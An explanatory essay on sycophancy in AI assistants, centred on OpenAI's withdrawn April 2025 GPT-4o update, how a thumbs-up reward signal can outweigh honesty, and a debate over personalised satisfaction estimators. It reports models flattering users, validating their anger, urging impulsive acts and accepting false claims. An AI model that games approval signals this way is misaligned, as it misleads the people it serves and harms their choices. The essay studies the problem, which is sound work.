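OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it added that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main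 reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A simple sum shows how an extra signal can do this:

reward = main signal + w · thumbs signal

Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower than an honest one on the main signal and 1 point higher on the thumbs signal. Training favours the honest reply if w, the weight on the thumbs signal, is below 0.4, and the flattering one if w is above 0.4. Raising w can therefore reduce the main signal's influence even if the main signal itself doesn't change.

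OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's account is therefore better evidence about testing than about the effect of thumbs data. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response. A perfect satisfaction estimator would have supported the same decision, because the test measured much the same thing as the new training signal.

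*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (2025)* describes an estimator that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates of an assistant, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the real rates. With only ten updates, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.8, which is still high. Love reactions also correlated with users staying longer. The paper warns against using the estimator alone, because it mainly captures positive tone, and recommends separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

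Broader training signals seem to limit the problem without solving it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is used to score replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best from a growing number of them. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen changed little. Thumbs alone might reward such replies. The preference model didn't, but it didn't discourage them either. The model that labelled replies as disempowering was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

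### The dispute over personalisation

An estimator fitted to Ana learns what she rates highly, so if she likes to hear that she is in the right, it will give high scores to replies that take her side. *LLM-Rubric* warned of this, and Williams and colleagues expect the behaviour they found to get worse if developers train a separate model for each user. Their experiment supports that concern, because the chatbot did the most harm to the few users it could win over and treated everyone else well.

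A shared estimator reflects the majority's preferences, so if most people prefer flattery, it rewards flattering everyone. A personalised one can learn which users would rather hear what is wrong with their plans. Personalisation could therefore reduce the total amount of flattery while concentrating it on the people who enjoy it most. Whether that is better depends on how much the flattery harms them.

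Most of the newer evidence concerns assistants that receive information about the user, not estimators fitted to a user's ratings. It is mixed:

- *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs (2025)* found that some models agreed with users more when they had a stored profile of the user. Llama 4 Scout showed no such increase from profiles, and GPT 5.1 showed none from earlier conversations with the user.
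- *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence (2026)* tested nine models. On posts about personal conflicts, seven of them wrote significantly more validating replies when they had information about the user, but this didn't systematically change whom they blamed. On open requests for advice, personalised replies offered more emotional support but accepted the user's view of the problem less often.
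- OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

The study of nine models is the most informative because it separates sympathy from agreement. Its results suggest that a model can use what it knows about someone to write more kindly without changing its verdict. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from the verdict.

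An assistant may also agree more because it has information about this particular user, or because any description of a person has that effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization (2026)* sets up a test of this by giving a model the user's own profile, the profile of a very different person, or none. The same comparison would be useful for a personalised estimator. If the estimator scores agreement higher when given anyone's profile, the problem is how it uses profiles, not what it has learned about Ana.

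Supporters of personalisation reply that an answer is bad if it ignores what the person needs. A travel plan full of stairs is a bad plan for someone in a wheelchair, however accurate it is. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour, saying that one default personality can't suit 500 million people a week. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a model that remembers a user's values could make distortion less likely, since it could point out when a drafted message conflicts with those values. A personalised estimator would help only if it learned the user's values and not just which answers the user rates 5.

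Supporters can also measure correctness separately. *OP-Bench (2026)*, for example, checks whether assistants with a memory accept false statements related to a user's profile, confirm events they have no record of, or go along with exaggerated claims about values. A developer can then require every reply to pass the correctness check and use predicted satisfaction only to choose among those that pass. This is safer than adding the two scores, because in a sum a large enough gain in satisfaction can outweigh an error.

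The check works best when there is a fact to look up. It would reject the reply that misstated the law to Ana and, with access to the booking system, would catch a false claim that a booking had succeeded. The filter that Williams and colleagues tried shows the check's limits, since a question about the weather in New York contains no false statement. Advice about personal conflicts is even harder to check because there is often no agreed answer to compare it with.

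For such advice, a developer can ask for a second rating some weeks later, which fits OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Second ratings would reveal some regret, though many users won't answer. But in the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what other people think and feel. If the assistant convinces Ana that her friend pulled out for selfish reasons, she can't check that in a database, and she may still be glad of the advice a year later.
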